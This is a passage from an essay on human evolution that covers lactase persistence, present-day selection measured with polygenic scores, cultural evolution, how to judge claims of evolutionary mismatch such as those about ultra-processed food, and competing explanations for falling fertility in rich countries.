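The genetic response was slow. Residues in pots show that people in Europe used milk by about 7000 BC, but lactase persistence became common there only around 1000 BC. Richard Evershed and colleagues, who compared the two records in 2022, argue that most people could drink some milk with no more than cramps or diarrhoea. They think selection acted mainly during famines and epidemics, when diarrhoea could kill.

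People without the variant also found ways to eat dairy products. Fermentation removes much of the lactose, and herders in Mongolia live largely on dairy although few of them have lactase persistence. So dairying created strong selection for the variant in Europe but apparently much less in Mongolia. People in both places already wanted food, and the genetic change in Europe affected their ability to digest lactose. There is no equally clear case in which a cultural practice changed an inborn want.

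### Selection in living populations

Researchers also look for present-day selection by checking who has more children. They use polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many gene variants to predict a trait. If people with a high score for some trait have fewer children than others, the average score will fall in the next generation.

Jonathan Beauchamp estimated in 2016 that natural selection was reducing education by about a month and a half per generation among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) found something similar among about 400,000 British people. Genetic scores that predicted higher earnings, more education and better health also tended to predict fewer children. The effects were small. They were stronger among people with low incomes and reversed among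 women who had their first child at 22 or later.

Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, used a survey of 8,827 white Americans. By also counting the participants' siblings and grandchildren, they could estimate selection in the generations before and after. The pattern was broadly the same in all three, which matters because small effects in the same direction add up. For cognitive performance, they estimated a genetic change of −0.055 standard deviations per generation. On the assumption that heritability is 51%, this would lower IQ by

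0.055 × √0.51 × 15 ≈ 0.6 points

per generation. They call this figure only a guess, because it also depends on how well the scores capture the relevant genes and on everything else staying the same.

Over the late twentieth century, IQ scores, education and life expectancy all rose, people had children later and fewer of them smoked. Hugh-Jones and Edwards believe that the underlying genetic scores were moving the other way in each case. Both can happen at once because a trait depends on circumstances as well as genes. If new schools and longer compulsory education added two years of schooling in a generation while selection took away a month and a half, the average would rise by 22.5 months instead of 24, and nobody would notice the difference.

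*Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* makes the same point about motherhood. Selection strongly favours women who have children early, yet in the second half of the twentieth century women in Europe and the United States began having them much later. Depressive symptoms and asthma, however, became more common, as the genetic trends would predict, although that match could easily be a coincidence.

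The polygenic scores in these studies are correlations found in one kind of society, and part of the score for education may reflect the homes in which people grew up. The results also come mainly from people of European ancestry in two rich countries. I trust them more on the direction of selection in those groups than on its size, and I don't trust them at all as a forecast for the next ten generations.

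### Is culture taking over?

In 2025 Timothy Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, argued that culture is replacing genes as the main way in which people inherit useful traits. In the preprint of their paper, Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, base part of the argument on an equation from animal breeding:

ΔZ = h²S / G

Here ΔZ is the change in a trait per unit of time, h² is the share of differences in the trait that people inherit, S is how strongly selection favours some versions of the trait over others, and G is the generation time. For genes, G is the time between a parent's birth and her child's. For culture, it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be very short. If h² and S were the same for both, but G was one year for culture and 29 years for genes, culture would change 29 times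 as fast.

Waring and Wood divide the transition into three stages. In the first, genes for learning from others spread. Wilson's image of genes holding culture on a leash applies only to this stage. In the second, genes and culture evolve together, as they did with milk. In the third, culture solves problems before genes can respond. For example, people who have trouble digesting milk can now take lactase pills, and a woman who could not have given birth naturally can have a caesarean. Waring and Wood think humans have recently entered this last stage. They also expect groups to come to matter more than individuals, perhaps until societies evolve as "superorganisms".

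The claim about speed is well supported, at least for technology. Wood says in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, "Cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast". But fast change is not necessarily useful. A want that leaves people with fewer children can spread quickly from friend to friend, and the equation applies equally to that want and to a better plough.

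It is harder to say whether culture is "taking over". Waring and Wood propose measuring culture's share of the differences between people that genes and culture together explain. In a country where everyone who needs glasses has them, culture has largely solved the problem of poor eyesight. But because everyone has the same solution, culture explains none of the remaining differences in how well people see. If genes explain some of those differences, the measure is zero, as if culture had no effect. Comparing countries with and without glasses would give a very different answer. Waring and Wood accept that genes still have an "overwhelmingly large role" in shaping human traits.

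Faster cultural change doesn't necessarily weaken natural selection. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on immune traits became stronger in the Bronze Age, plausibly because people had new diets, lived in larger populations and lived closer to their animals. Medicine has since weakened selection by keeping alive many people who would once have died young. But when nearly all children survive, differences in fitness come mostly from how many children people have. Contraception lets people choose how many to have, so selection can act more directly on whether they want children.

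## What counts as a mismatch, and for whom it is bad

Culture can change people's surroundings much faster than genes can respond, so a want that once helped people to reproduce may start to do the opposite. Biologists call this a mismatch. Researchers have used the idea to explain obesity, short sight, depression and much else. Some of these explanations are probably right, but anyone who dislikes some part of modern life can call it a mismatch, so we need to know what would count as evidence for one.

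### A trait and two environments

*Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao, Wilson and Sober, ProSocial World, 2024) explains what a claim of mismatch needs. It starts with a trait (T), the environment in which the trait evolved (E1) and a new environment (E2). The trait is mismatched if it does harm in E2 that it did not do in E1.

Their clearest example is pond insects, which find water by looking for the polarised light (light that vibrates mainly in one direction) that it reflects. Solar panels polarise light more strongly than water does. When Gábor Horváth and colleagues gave several species a choice in 2010, the insects preferred the panels and laid their eggs on them.

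A well-supported claim would show that:

- a definite population has the trait and passes it on, through genes or through learning;
- the trait already existed in the old environment and, if the claim is that it was useful there, that it raised fitness and how;
- some particular feature of the new environment makes it harmful, as the panels' polarised light does;
- the harm is real, and a known mechanism connects it to the trait.

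Few cases have good evidence on every point, and Lloyd and colleagues say that support for a mismatch comes in degrees. They also warn that the trait can be hard to identify. Heart disease caused by clogged arteries may hardly have existed among our ancestors, so the disease itself cannot be the old trait. The trait would have to be something like an appetite or a way of digesting fat that leads to the disease only on a modern diet.

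A trait's fitness also has to be compared with that of an alternative trait in the same environment. Suppose that people with a strong liking for energy-rich food once averaged 2.1 surviving children and people with a weak liking averaged 2.0, and that medicine has since raised these averages to 2.3 and 2.4. The strong liking has become a mismatch, even though people who have it leave more children than their ancestors did. Someone who compared only 2.1 with 2.3 would wrongly conclude that it had become more useful. Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, avoids this error by defining a mismatch as a case in which selection no longer favours gene variants that used to be adaptive.

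It also matters which alternative the trait is compared with. An insect with no attraction to polarised light would have trouble finding water, so the attraction may still be worth having. An insect that could tell panels from water would do better.

Lloyd and colleagues define mismatch more broadly than Manus does. They include traits that were useless or harmful in the old environment, and count harm to welfare as well as to fitness. The narrower definition is better for asking whether people's wants still serve reproduction, because a disease of old age can cause great suffering while hardly affecting fitness.

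### Harms with other causes

One copy of the sickle-cell gene variant protects people against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease. Where malaria is common, this is a trade-off, because the benefit and the harm occur in the same environment. If a family with the variant moves to Norway, the harm continues without the benefit, and the variant becomes a mismatch.

A harm can also be a by-product. People sometimes choke because food has to pass the opening of the windpipe on its way down. Choking never helped anyone, but our ancestors choked too, so a new environment is not the cause.

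Some traits change with circumstances and still work well. A gardener who spends more time outside as the days get longer tans gradually, which protects her skin. An office worker who flies to a beach in January burns, even though his skin responds to sunlight in the same way as hers. Only his case is a mismatch, because hardly any of his ancestors went from months of shade to strong sun in a day.

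It is harder to judge responses that happen early in life. Towards the end of the Second World War, the German occupation caused a seven-month famine in the Netherlands. People who were in the womb at the time later had more diet-related disease than those born earlier or later. Perhaps the foetuses adjusted their metabolism for a lifetime of scarcity and then grew up with plenty of food, which would be a mismatch. Or perhaps hunger damaged them. If they had adjusted, they should have stayed fairly healthy on a sparse diet, but damage would probably have shown on any diet.

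Harmful customs can spread by copying without any mismatch. Celibacy left the Shakers with no children, but people have always been able to pick up harmful customs from one another. Calling the readiness to copy a mismatch requires showing that copying once served fitness better than it does now. That may be true if people once copied mainly relatives and now copy celebrities, but it needs separate evidence.

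A custom can itself be the trait that no longer fits its environment. After Italy gave its regions more power in the 1970s, the political scientist Robert Putnam found that the northern regions governed themselves more efficiently than the southern ones. Northerners had a long tradition of cooperating as equals, while southerners were used to competing for the favour of superiors. Lloyd and colleagues regard this as a cultural mismatch, but the example is about how well governments work, and we can infer little from it about how many children anyone had.

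### Evolutionary traps

Biologists call the solar panels an evolutionary trap. An animal in such a trap chooses a harmful option over a better one because it relies on a cue that no longer leads to good results. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards light, which used to lead them to the sea but now often leads them inland to beach houses, where they die. *The evolution of personality disorders* mentions seabirds that eat floating plastic in preference to fish. Many mismatches involve no such choice. For example, birds on remote islands often lose their fear of mammals, so they don't flee when people bring in predators.

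Even very strong selection may not get a species out of a trap in time. Turtles that head for the houses leave no offspring, but a population can die out before enough turtles with better habits replace them.

A trap can be especially effective if an artificial object provides more of the cue than anything in nature. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied such "supernormal" stimuli in herring gulls. Adults have a red spot near the tip of their yellow bill, and chicks peck at it to get food. In experiments he published with Albert Perdeck in 1950, Tinbergen showed chicks various models and counted their pecks. A thin red rod with three white bands drew about a quarter more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head.

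A chick can prefer a banded rod that looks little like its parent because selection acts on a preference only through the objects that animals actually meet. A chick that pecks most at thin, red things with strong contrast will find its parent's bill. No parent had a bill like the rod, so preferring one never left a chick hungry. The rod also did little harm to the chicks in the experiment. A supernormal stimulus causes a mismatch only if it is common and harmful enough to reduce fitness.

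In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were making a more harmful mistake by trying to mate with beer bottles on the roadside. The bottles were brown and shiny with small bumps near the base, rather like the females' wing cases but much larger. Gwynne and Rentz put out four more bottles, which soon attracted males too. The beetles stayed on the bottles until someone removed them, and ants were attacking one beetle. A male on a bottle is not fathering offspring, but Gwynne and Rentz saw only a handful of beetles and did not measure whether the population suffered.

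### Old appetites and modern food

Food is the most familiar human example. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) describes the liking for sweetness as a rule to eat sweet-tasting food at once. Shops now sell sweet food all year round, and in many countries much of what people eat is ultra-processed, meaning made mostly from refined ingredients and additives.

People in richer countries have more body fat on average, which could be because they eat more or because they move less. Herman Pontzer and colleagues compared these explanations in 2025, using measurements of how much energy was burned by 4,213 adults from 34 populations, including foragers, herders and farmers. People in richer populations burned more energy in total because they were bigger. After adjusting for body size, they burned about 6–11% less, but this accounted for only around a tenth of their extra fat.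 Eating more therefore seems to be a much larger cause than moving less. In the 25 populations with data on diet, people also tended to have more body fat where they ate more ultra-processed food, though this correlation cannot show that the food was responsible.

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*. Twenty adults lived in a hospital research unit for four weeks and ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for the other two, in random order. The researchers offered them about twice as much food as they needed and matched the meals for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre. People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while they lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one.

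People rated both diets about equally pleasant, which suggests that the ultra-processed meals were not a supernormal stimulus for taste, since people should then have enjoyed them more. They ate the ultra-processed food faster, and its solid part contained about 85% more energy per gram. They also ate the same amount of protein on both diets. The ultra-processed diet contained slightly less protein, so if people kept eating until they had enough, that could explain up to half of the difference in how much energy they ate.

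Later work supports the idea that eating speed matters. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* reports a trial in which both diets were about 95% ultra-processed, but people ate one more slowly. The speed affected how much they ate over two weeks. A new analysis of Hall's data, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, found that people on the unprocessed diet chose larger meals with fewer calories. Perhaps appetite still works fairly well with the kinds of food it evolved to handle.

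The size of the effect is uncertain. In Hall's trial, people gradually ate less of the ultra-processed diet, but in the final week they still ate 459 kcal a day more than on the other diet. In a Japanese trial the difference was 813.5 kcal a day, but the trial included only nine men, who spent a week on each diet. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, 55 overweight adults in England received each diet for eight weeks, and both diets met national guidelines. They lost 1.05% of their weight on ultra-processed food and 2.06% on minimally processed food.

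Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, objects that none of these trials isolates the effect of processing, because the diets also differed in other ways. He adds that in the English trial, 18% dropped out while eating the alternative diet and nobody did while eating ultra-processed food. His objection matters more for regulating processing than for the mismatch hypothesis, which requires only that something about modern food leads people to overeat because their appetites evolved for older diets. Soft food with a lot of energy per gram would be enough.

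### Has anyone shown that fitness suffers?

These trials measured eating and weight, which are only distantly related to how many surviving children a person has. *Effect of ultra-processed food consumption on male reproductive and metabolic health* (Preston, Iversen and colleagues, 2025) came closer by studying reproductive health. In it, 43 young men each ate an ultra-processed diet and an unprocessed diet for three weeks each, with calories fixed at an adequate level for some men and an excessive level for others. The men weighed 1.3–1.4 kg more after the ultra-processed diet.

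Among the men who received too many calories, the ultra-processed diet also reduced a hormone that helps produce sperm. Their sperm seemed to be fewer and less mobile, but neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Louie notes that three weeks is less time than the body takes to make sperm. The diets also differed greatly in nutrition, with 51 g of added sugar per 1,000 kcal in one and 2.5 g in the other. The study did not report any conceptions or births.

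The claim that modern diets reduce fitness is much older than these trials. According to *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, the geneticist James Neel argued in the 1950s that high levels of fat and salt were creating new selection on human metabolism and reducing reproduction. Severe obesity can make it harder to conceive. But many of the diseases caused by overeating do most of their harm after people have had their children, and good health does not guarantee a large family. In Britain, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found that people with genetic scores for better health tended to have fewer children.

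To show a loss of fitness, researchers would have to compare people who differ in inherited appetite and count their surviving children and grandchildren. Until someone does, food is a good example of an old want that damages health in a new environment, but only a possible mismatch in the narrower sense. Low fertility in rich countries is also a possible mismatch, but there the loss of fitness is much more obvious than any harm to the people who choose it.

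### Do people build a world that suits them?

In *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, Laland and Brown (2006) doubt that people are unusually badly adapted to modern life. They start from niche construction, the process by which organisms change their own surroundings. Termites build mounds that keep their young at a steady temperature. Earthworms still have bodies suited to the water their ancestors lived in, but they can live on land because their burrowing makes it easier to draw water from the soil.

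People do this more than any other animal. A heated house in Finland looks nothing like the African savannah, but the person inside is about as warm as her ancestors were. People can also use culture to deal with dangers they create. Crowded towns spread typhoid, for example, and people eventually built sewers. If culture doesn't solve a problem, people may adapt through natural selection. Yam farmers in West Africa cleared forest, which left standing water where mosquitoes could breed, and the sickle-cell variant became more common as malaria spread.

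Laland and Brown regard population growth as the best evidence that most modern behaviour is adaptive. The human population grew rapidly after people took up farming, even though conditions were very different from those of the Pleistocene. If most modern behaviour were maladaptive, they argue, the population should be shrinking.

*The Niche Construction Perspective* describes a dispute among biologists over whether niche construction is a cause of evolution in its own right. The argument about lag doesn't depend on the answer, but it does depend on what people are trying to achieve when they change their surroundings. Gluckman, Low and Hanson (2020) argue in *Anthropocene-related disease* that people increasingly do this for comfort, wealth and stimulation, and only partly for survival and reproduction. A termite mound stays much the same for many generations, whereas people keep changing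 their world and never reach an equilibrium with it.

I think this is the best reply to Laland and Brown. People do build a world that suits their wants, but it serves their fitness only as far as those wants still do. For example, a street full of bakeries suits the human sense of taste but may not serve people's fitness.

Genetic evolution is also probably slower than Laland and Brown suggest. They cite a review of 63 studies, mostly of other species, in which selection was typically strong enough to change a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years for humans. But a trait changes that fast only if selection keeps favoring change in the same direction. In the ancient DNA that Akbari and colleagues studied, genetic scores linked to schooling, income and test results took 10,000 years to change by about one standard deviation.

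Population growth shows that farming and medicine together raised the number of surviving children, but not that every want still helps. In the example of the two appetites, both groups had more surviving children than their ancestors did, so the population would have grown even though the stronger appetite had become a mismatch.

Laland and Brown accept that there are exceptions, such as people's taste for salt, fat and sugar. In 2006 they suggested that diet pills might one day solve this problem, and drugs that reduce appetite have begun to do so. They are right that a strange new environment is not in itself evidence of a mismatch. A refrigerator, for example, is new but does the same job as a squirrel's store of acorns.

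### Genes, people and customs

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that selection preserves whichever genes leave the most copies, even if they make the bodies that carry them suffer. He suggested that ideas, tunes and customs, which he called memes, can spread from mind to mind in a similar way. Genes and memes don't want anything, so when biologists say something is in a gene's "interest", they only mean that it makes copies of the gene more common.

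People have interests, such as health, friendship and whatever else they care about. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) that these interests can conflict with what spreads genes or memes. A pianist who loves her work and never has children has low fitness, but she may have an excellent life. A man who cannot bear to earn less than his neighbours may work every weekend and enjoy little of it. In many societies his rank would have brought him more children, but each promotion would soon have stopped pleasing him.

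Smoking has spread as a custom because teenagers copy their friends. It is bad for smokers, but most of those it kills have already had their children, so it probably shortens their lives more than it reduces their reproductive fitness. Heroin addiction at twenty can ruin both a person's health and their chance of having a family.

In *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, Schulz (2014) discusses what happens when people change their wants to match what they can get. Suppose a girl who is not allowed to go to school stops wanting to learn to read. She now gets more of what she wants, but few people would say she is better off. Most biologists see nothing wrong in principle with an organism changing its surroundings to suit itself, but most economists and philosophers are suspicious of wants that change in this way. Satisfying a person's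 wants therefore does not always make her better off, whatever its effect on her fitness.

Stanovich thinks people should resist wants that harm them while spreading genes or memes. But they have to judge those wants by values that also came from genes and culture. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who repair their ship at sea while standing on its other planks. They can replace any plank, but not all of them at once. The pianist can ask whether she really enjoys performing or only wants applause, but she has to rely on her other values to answer.

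An environment in which people's wants served their fitness was not necessarily a good place to live. Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan calculated in 2007 that only about 57% of children in the forager groups they studied survived to age 15. People can also fix a mismatch without restoring the old environment. Dark-skinned people who move to less sunny countries can become short of vitamin D, but they can take a supplement. Horváth and colleagues made the solar panels 10 to 26 times less attractive to insects by adding white borders.

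## Why people with more resources have fewer children

Most couples in rich countries could feed and house five or six children, nearly all of whom would survive to adulthood, but few have more than two. Over the past two centuries, families have shrunk almost everywhere. If people still used their resources to leave as many descendants as possible, families should have grown along with incomes.

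### Two centuries of falling births

Demographers usually measure births by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life. Where few people die young, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration.

Births began to fall first in France, where the decline was under way by about 1800. By 1850 French women were having about 3.5 children on average, while English women were having about five. This was more than a century before the contraceptive pill, and French couples relied mostly on withdrawal and abstinence. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) dates the start of the decline to between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe, North America and Australia, and to between 1965 and 1985 in most of Asia, Latin America and the Middle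 East. In Africa it began only around the 1980s, according to Liu and Lummaa (2013).

The world's total fertility rate fell from about 5.3 in 1963 to about 2.2 today (James, 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*). The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think it may have dropped below replacement in 2026 for the first time in history, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026). Replacement for the whole world is slightly above 2.1 because more children die in poor countries. About 68% of people live in countries with rates below 2.1, according to UN figures in Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries* (2026).

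The American fertility rate fell from 3.65 in 1960 to 1.57 in 2025 (Chamie, *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*, 2026). In 2025, the rate was 1.50 in Australia (Australian Bureau of Statistics, *Births, Australia, 2025*, 2026) and 1.32 in Germany (Statistisches Bundesamt, the country's statistics office). Japan's rate reached a record low of 1.14 (Xinhua, *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*). South Korea's rose slightly, but only to 0.80 (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026).

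These rates exaggerate the change in two ways. First, they drop for a while when women have children later, even if the women end up with just as many. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* describes such a delay in Europe, where first births have moved from before 25 to around 30 since about 1970. Second, many children used to die, so the number who grow up has fallen less than the number of births. The number who grow up has still fallen, to below two per woman in most rich countries.

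### Vining's problem

Sociobiologists, who explained social behaviour by natural selection, assumed that people use good circumstances to leave more descendants. But Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, pointed out that people in modern cities with more wealth, success or measured ability tended to have fewer children. Vining found the opposite pattern only among people who had their children between about 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising.

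*Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found that among Chilean women past childbearing age, those with a higher social position had fewer children. A general rise in the cost of children cannot explain this by itself. If children had become more expensive, as houses have, the rich should still have more of them than the poor. High-status men in small-scale societies do have somewhat more children than other men.

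The pattern is often reversed among men. *The reproductive ecology of industrial societies* uses a long-running survey of Americans who were young in 1979, in which men with higher incomes had more children, while women with higher incomes tended to have fewer. Nettle and Pollet (2008), in *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans*, found that richer British men had more children by age 46, mainly because fewer of them were childless.

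Comparing only fathers can hide the fact that rich men have more children on average than poor men, because it leaves out men with no children. Suppose 30% of poor men have no children and the rest have 2.4 on average, while 15% of rich men have none and the rest have 2.2. Rich fathers then have fewer children than poor fathers, but rich men overall average 0.85 × 2.2 = 1.87 children and poor men average 0.7 × 2.4 = 1.68. Poor men may be childless because they want no children, but more likely many of them have trouble finding a partner.

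The pattern among women can change too. Martin Kolk added up the lifetime incomes of Swedes born between 1940 and 1970. Men who earned more had more children, whatever decade they were born in. Among women born in the 1940s, higher earners had fewer children, but among women born towards the end of the period, higher earners had more. Vining's observation therefore does not hold for all modern societies, and in Sweden it has largely stopped being true.

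Unlike these comparisons, a lottery can separate the effect of money from the effect of being the kind of person who earns it. In *Fortunate Families?* (2023), David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues compared Swedes who won large prizes with similar players who won less. Men who won more were more likely to marry and had more children. The money made no clear difference to how many children women had. So money itself does not seem to put people off having children, but something that usually comes with it might, such as long schooling or a demanding job.

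### Do small families pay off later?

A couple with few children could still be maximising their fitness if those children did much better than they would have in a larger family. Birds face the same problem, because a large brood can starve. Mace notes in *When not to have another baby* that a "Darwinian demon" who reproduced as fast as possible would not succeed in the real world.

*When fecundity does not equal fitness* follows three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Among landless families, each additional child added less to the mother's fitness than the one before, because a smaller share of the children in large families survived to have children of their own. Landowning families did not show these diminishing returns.

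For a small family to leave more descendants than a large one today, each child would need a very large advantage. Suppose one couple has two children and another has four. If the four have two children each, the second couple has eight grandchildren, and the first couple can match them only if their two children have four each. A smaller advantage could also add up over time. If the smaller family's descendants had 10% more children than the larger family's in every generation, they would catch up after about eight generations, or more than two centuries.

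Kaplan, Lancaster, Bock and Johnson tested the idea in 1995 with data on 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men who grew up with fewer brothers and sisters had more education and higher incomes, but they did not have more children. The men with the most children also had the most grandchildren. However, this covers only two generations, and a family's wealth could lead to more descendants in later ones.

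In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) traced 13,672 people born in a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and their registered descendants up to 2009. To estimate the fitness of each person in the original group, they calculated how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, given the descendant's sex, age and existing children. They then weighted these numbers by relatedness and added them up.

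Growing up in a small family helped children succeed. Pupils from families with seven or more children scored about a third of a standard deviation lower in school than pupils from families with one or two, after adjusting for their parents' social position. Fewer of them went to university, and they earned less. Smaller advantages lasted into the great-grandchildren's generation.

None of this led to more descendants. Among the people born in Uppsala, estimated fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children, even in the largest families. They had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than would have maximized their fitness. Sons of poorer parents were more often childless, so a higher social position did help men reproduce in that generation, but the advantage did not last among their descendants.

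Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data and studied only one part of Sweden, where the state pays for much of what children need. With only four generations of data, they also can't rule out that wealthy families do better in some rare catastrophe. But the theory holds only if the advantage grows over time, and the Swedish families showed no sign of such an advantage even after several generations. Having a small family in a modern society therefore almost certainly reduces fitness.

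### Four explanations

Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, separates the question of why low fertility began from the questions of why it spread and why it lasts. That is useful here, because the main explanations are better at answering different questions, and more than one of them can be true:

- Contraception separated sex from children. The desire for sex used to be enough to produce babies, and now it is not. If this is the main cause, births should fall when effective contraception arrives.
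- People's drive for status now uses up what they could spend on children. Wealth and rank once helped people to raise more children, but there is no limit to how much someone can spend on a career, a better neighbourhood or a child's education. Small families should then raise descendants' position without raising their number, and births should be lowest where competition costs most.
- Children take more time and schooling than they used to. Births should fall when education pays better or when women can earn more. Extra money that costs no working time should not reduce them.
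- People learn to want small families from others. Family size should then depend on whom people talk to, read about and watch, even among neighbours who earn the same and pay the same prices.

The norm explanation does not require small families to improve anyone's fitness, because a want can spread between friends even if it leads the people who have it to have fewer children.

### What contraception can explain

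France is enough to show that the decline could begin without modern contraception. Several European countries also had fertility rates below replacement in the 1930s, a generation before the pill. Couples who badly wanted to avoid another child often could, though not reliably.

Better contraception still makes a difference. In 1977 health workers in Matlab, a rural part of Bangladesh, began offering contraceptives door to door in about half of the villages. Joshi and Schultz (2013), in *Family Planning and Women's and Children's Health*, found that births there fell by about 17% compared with the other villages. The workers also provided health care for mothers and children, which may explain part of the fall. Even so, a fall this large suggests that many women had been having children they would have preferred to have later or not at all.

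But 17% is a small part of a fall from six children to two. The availability of the pill also does not explain why couples want to use contraception.

### The price of a child

Kaplan and colleagues begin their explanation with foragers, whose skills in hunting and finding food take years to learn. They argue that selection therefore made parents sensitive to how much a child would gain from more teaching and support. Parents did not have to decide how many children to have, because the mother's physical condition largely determined the number. She was less likely to conceive when food was short or she was breastfeeding. When she ate well, she could have the next baby sooner, so extra food led fairly directly to more children.

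A large income no longer brings more babies by itself, because a woman's ovaries respond to how much she eats but not to her savings. Her willingness to invest in her children, however, still depends on how much they would gain, and schooling has become far more valuable. Because health has improved, parents also expect to support every child to adulthood. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* adds that children no longer work to help support themselves and that parents have fewer relatives nearby to help.

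There is good evidence that the return on schooling affects births. In the early twentieth century many children in the American South had hookworm, an intestinal parasite that left them tired and slow to learn. After about 1910 a campaign to treat it made school more worthwhile for these children. Bleakley and Lange (2009), in *Chronic Disease Burden and the Interaction of Education, Fertility, and Growth*, found that schooling rose and births fell most where hookworm had been most common. Hookworm rarely kills, so parents are unlikely to have had fewer children simply because more of them survived.

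Raising children also takes time that parents could spend earning. Suppose that a child takes up half of a mother's working time for three years. This costs her £30,000 if she earns £20,000 a year, and £90,000 if she earns £60,000. Both amounts equal one and a half years' pay, and the better-paid woman can also afford more of everything. She will have fewer children only if the higher price affects her more than the higher income does. That could happen if, for example, a break permanently damages her career, or if she also expects to pay for private tutors.

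Fathers have usually given up less work than mothers when a child arrives, so a raise gives them more money without adding much to the earnings they lose by having a child. This fits the American survey, where higher incomes went with more children for men and fewer for women. It also fits the Swedish lottery, because a prize raises income but not wages. As child care improves and fathers do more at home, the difference between men and women should shrink, which is roughly what happened in Sweden.

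Lawson and Mace (2010) asked British mothers about the economic cost of children. Poorer and less educated mothers felt the cost of a second child most, but from the third child onwards, richer and better educated mothers felt it most. Richer parents' idea of what a child needs may have grown with their income. That would explain the result better than the price of food and clothes, which richer families can more easily afford.

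### Status that takes everything people can spend

A child's needs depend partly on what other children get. If one family hires a tutor, their daughter may get into a better university. If every family hires one, they are all poorer and the daughter has no advantage, but her parents cannot stop without putting her at a disadvantage. An inherited desire for status could therefore lead people to spend any amount of money on the children they have and feel that they cannot afford another, however rich they become.

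In South Korea, many children spend their evenings in private classes. *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2024) uses an economic model of families who care about how their children's education compares with that of other children. In the model, Korean births would be 28% higher without this comparison. Competition over education may therefore be an important cause of Korea's low birth rate. But a 28% increase would only raise the 2025 rate from 0.80 children per woman to about 1.0, which would still be one of the lowest in the world. The estimate also depends on the model, because no one can observe Korea without the competition.

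The data on Swedish families also give some support to the status explanation. Having few children helped descendants' education most in families that already had a high position, as one would expect if these families were competing for places at the top. But the finding fits the schooling explanation equally well, because educated parents may be better at turning time and money into good marks. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know whether parents care how much their children learn or only whether they learn more than others, and most data on family size do not show this.

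### Learning to want a small family

Lesley Newson and colleagues proposed in 2005 that families shrank because people spent less time with relatives. Your grandmother has an evolved reason to care whether you have children, because they would share her genes, while your colleagues have no such reason. When people move to towns and mix mostly with non-relatives, they hear less encouragement to have babies, and over time they come to see small families as normal. In later experiments, Newson and colleagues asked people to imagine advising a woman either as her relative or as her friend. Those who played relatives gave advice more favourable to having children. This supports one assumption of the theory, though role-play differs from real family life.

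Heidi Colleran and colleagues studied women in 22 rural communities in Poland. The number of children a woman had was more closely related to her neighbours' education than to her own. Women with little schooling had smaller families when they lived among educated women, and they also had more educated friends. It looks as if they copied the educated women around them, but communities with educated women may also have had better jobs or clinics, and women who wanted small families may have chosen different friends.

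To show that norms cause people to have fewer children, researchers need a change in what people see or hear that is unrelated to their incomes and the prices they face. The spread of television in Brazil came close to this, because the Globo network reached different parts of the country in different years. Brazil's fertility rate was around six births per woman in the 1960s, but Globo's hugely popular soap operas mostly showed small families. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one.

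*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) found that women's yearly chance of giving birth fell by about 5% once the television network Globo reached their area. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women well into their childbearing years. Parents in areas with Globo were also much more likely to name babies after current characters, so they were paying attention to the programmes. The programmes' content may not explain the whole drop, because Globo did not expand at random and watching television takes up evenings whatever is on. But the stronger effect on women later in their childbearing years fits the idea that they learned when to stop having children. A 5% effect also suggests that norms were a modest cause, since it explains only a little of the fall to 2.3 births per woman by 2000.

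Victorian Britain is a similar case. In 1877 Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant stood trial in London for republishing an American pamphlet about contraception. Newspapers covered the trial in detail, and the pamphlet sold more than 100,000 copies within months. British birth rates started to fall soon afterwards, but so much else was changing that the timing could be a coincidence.

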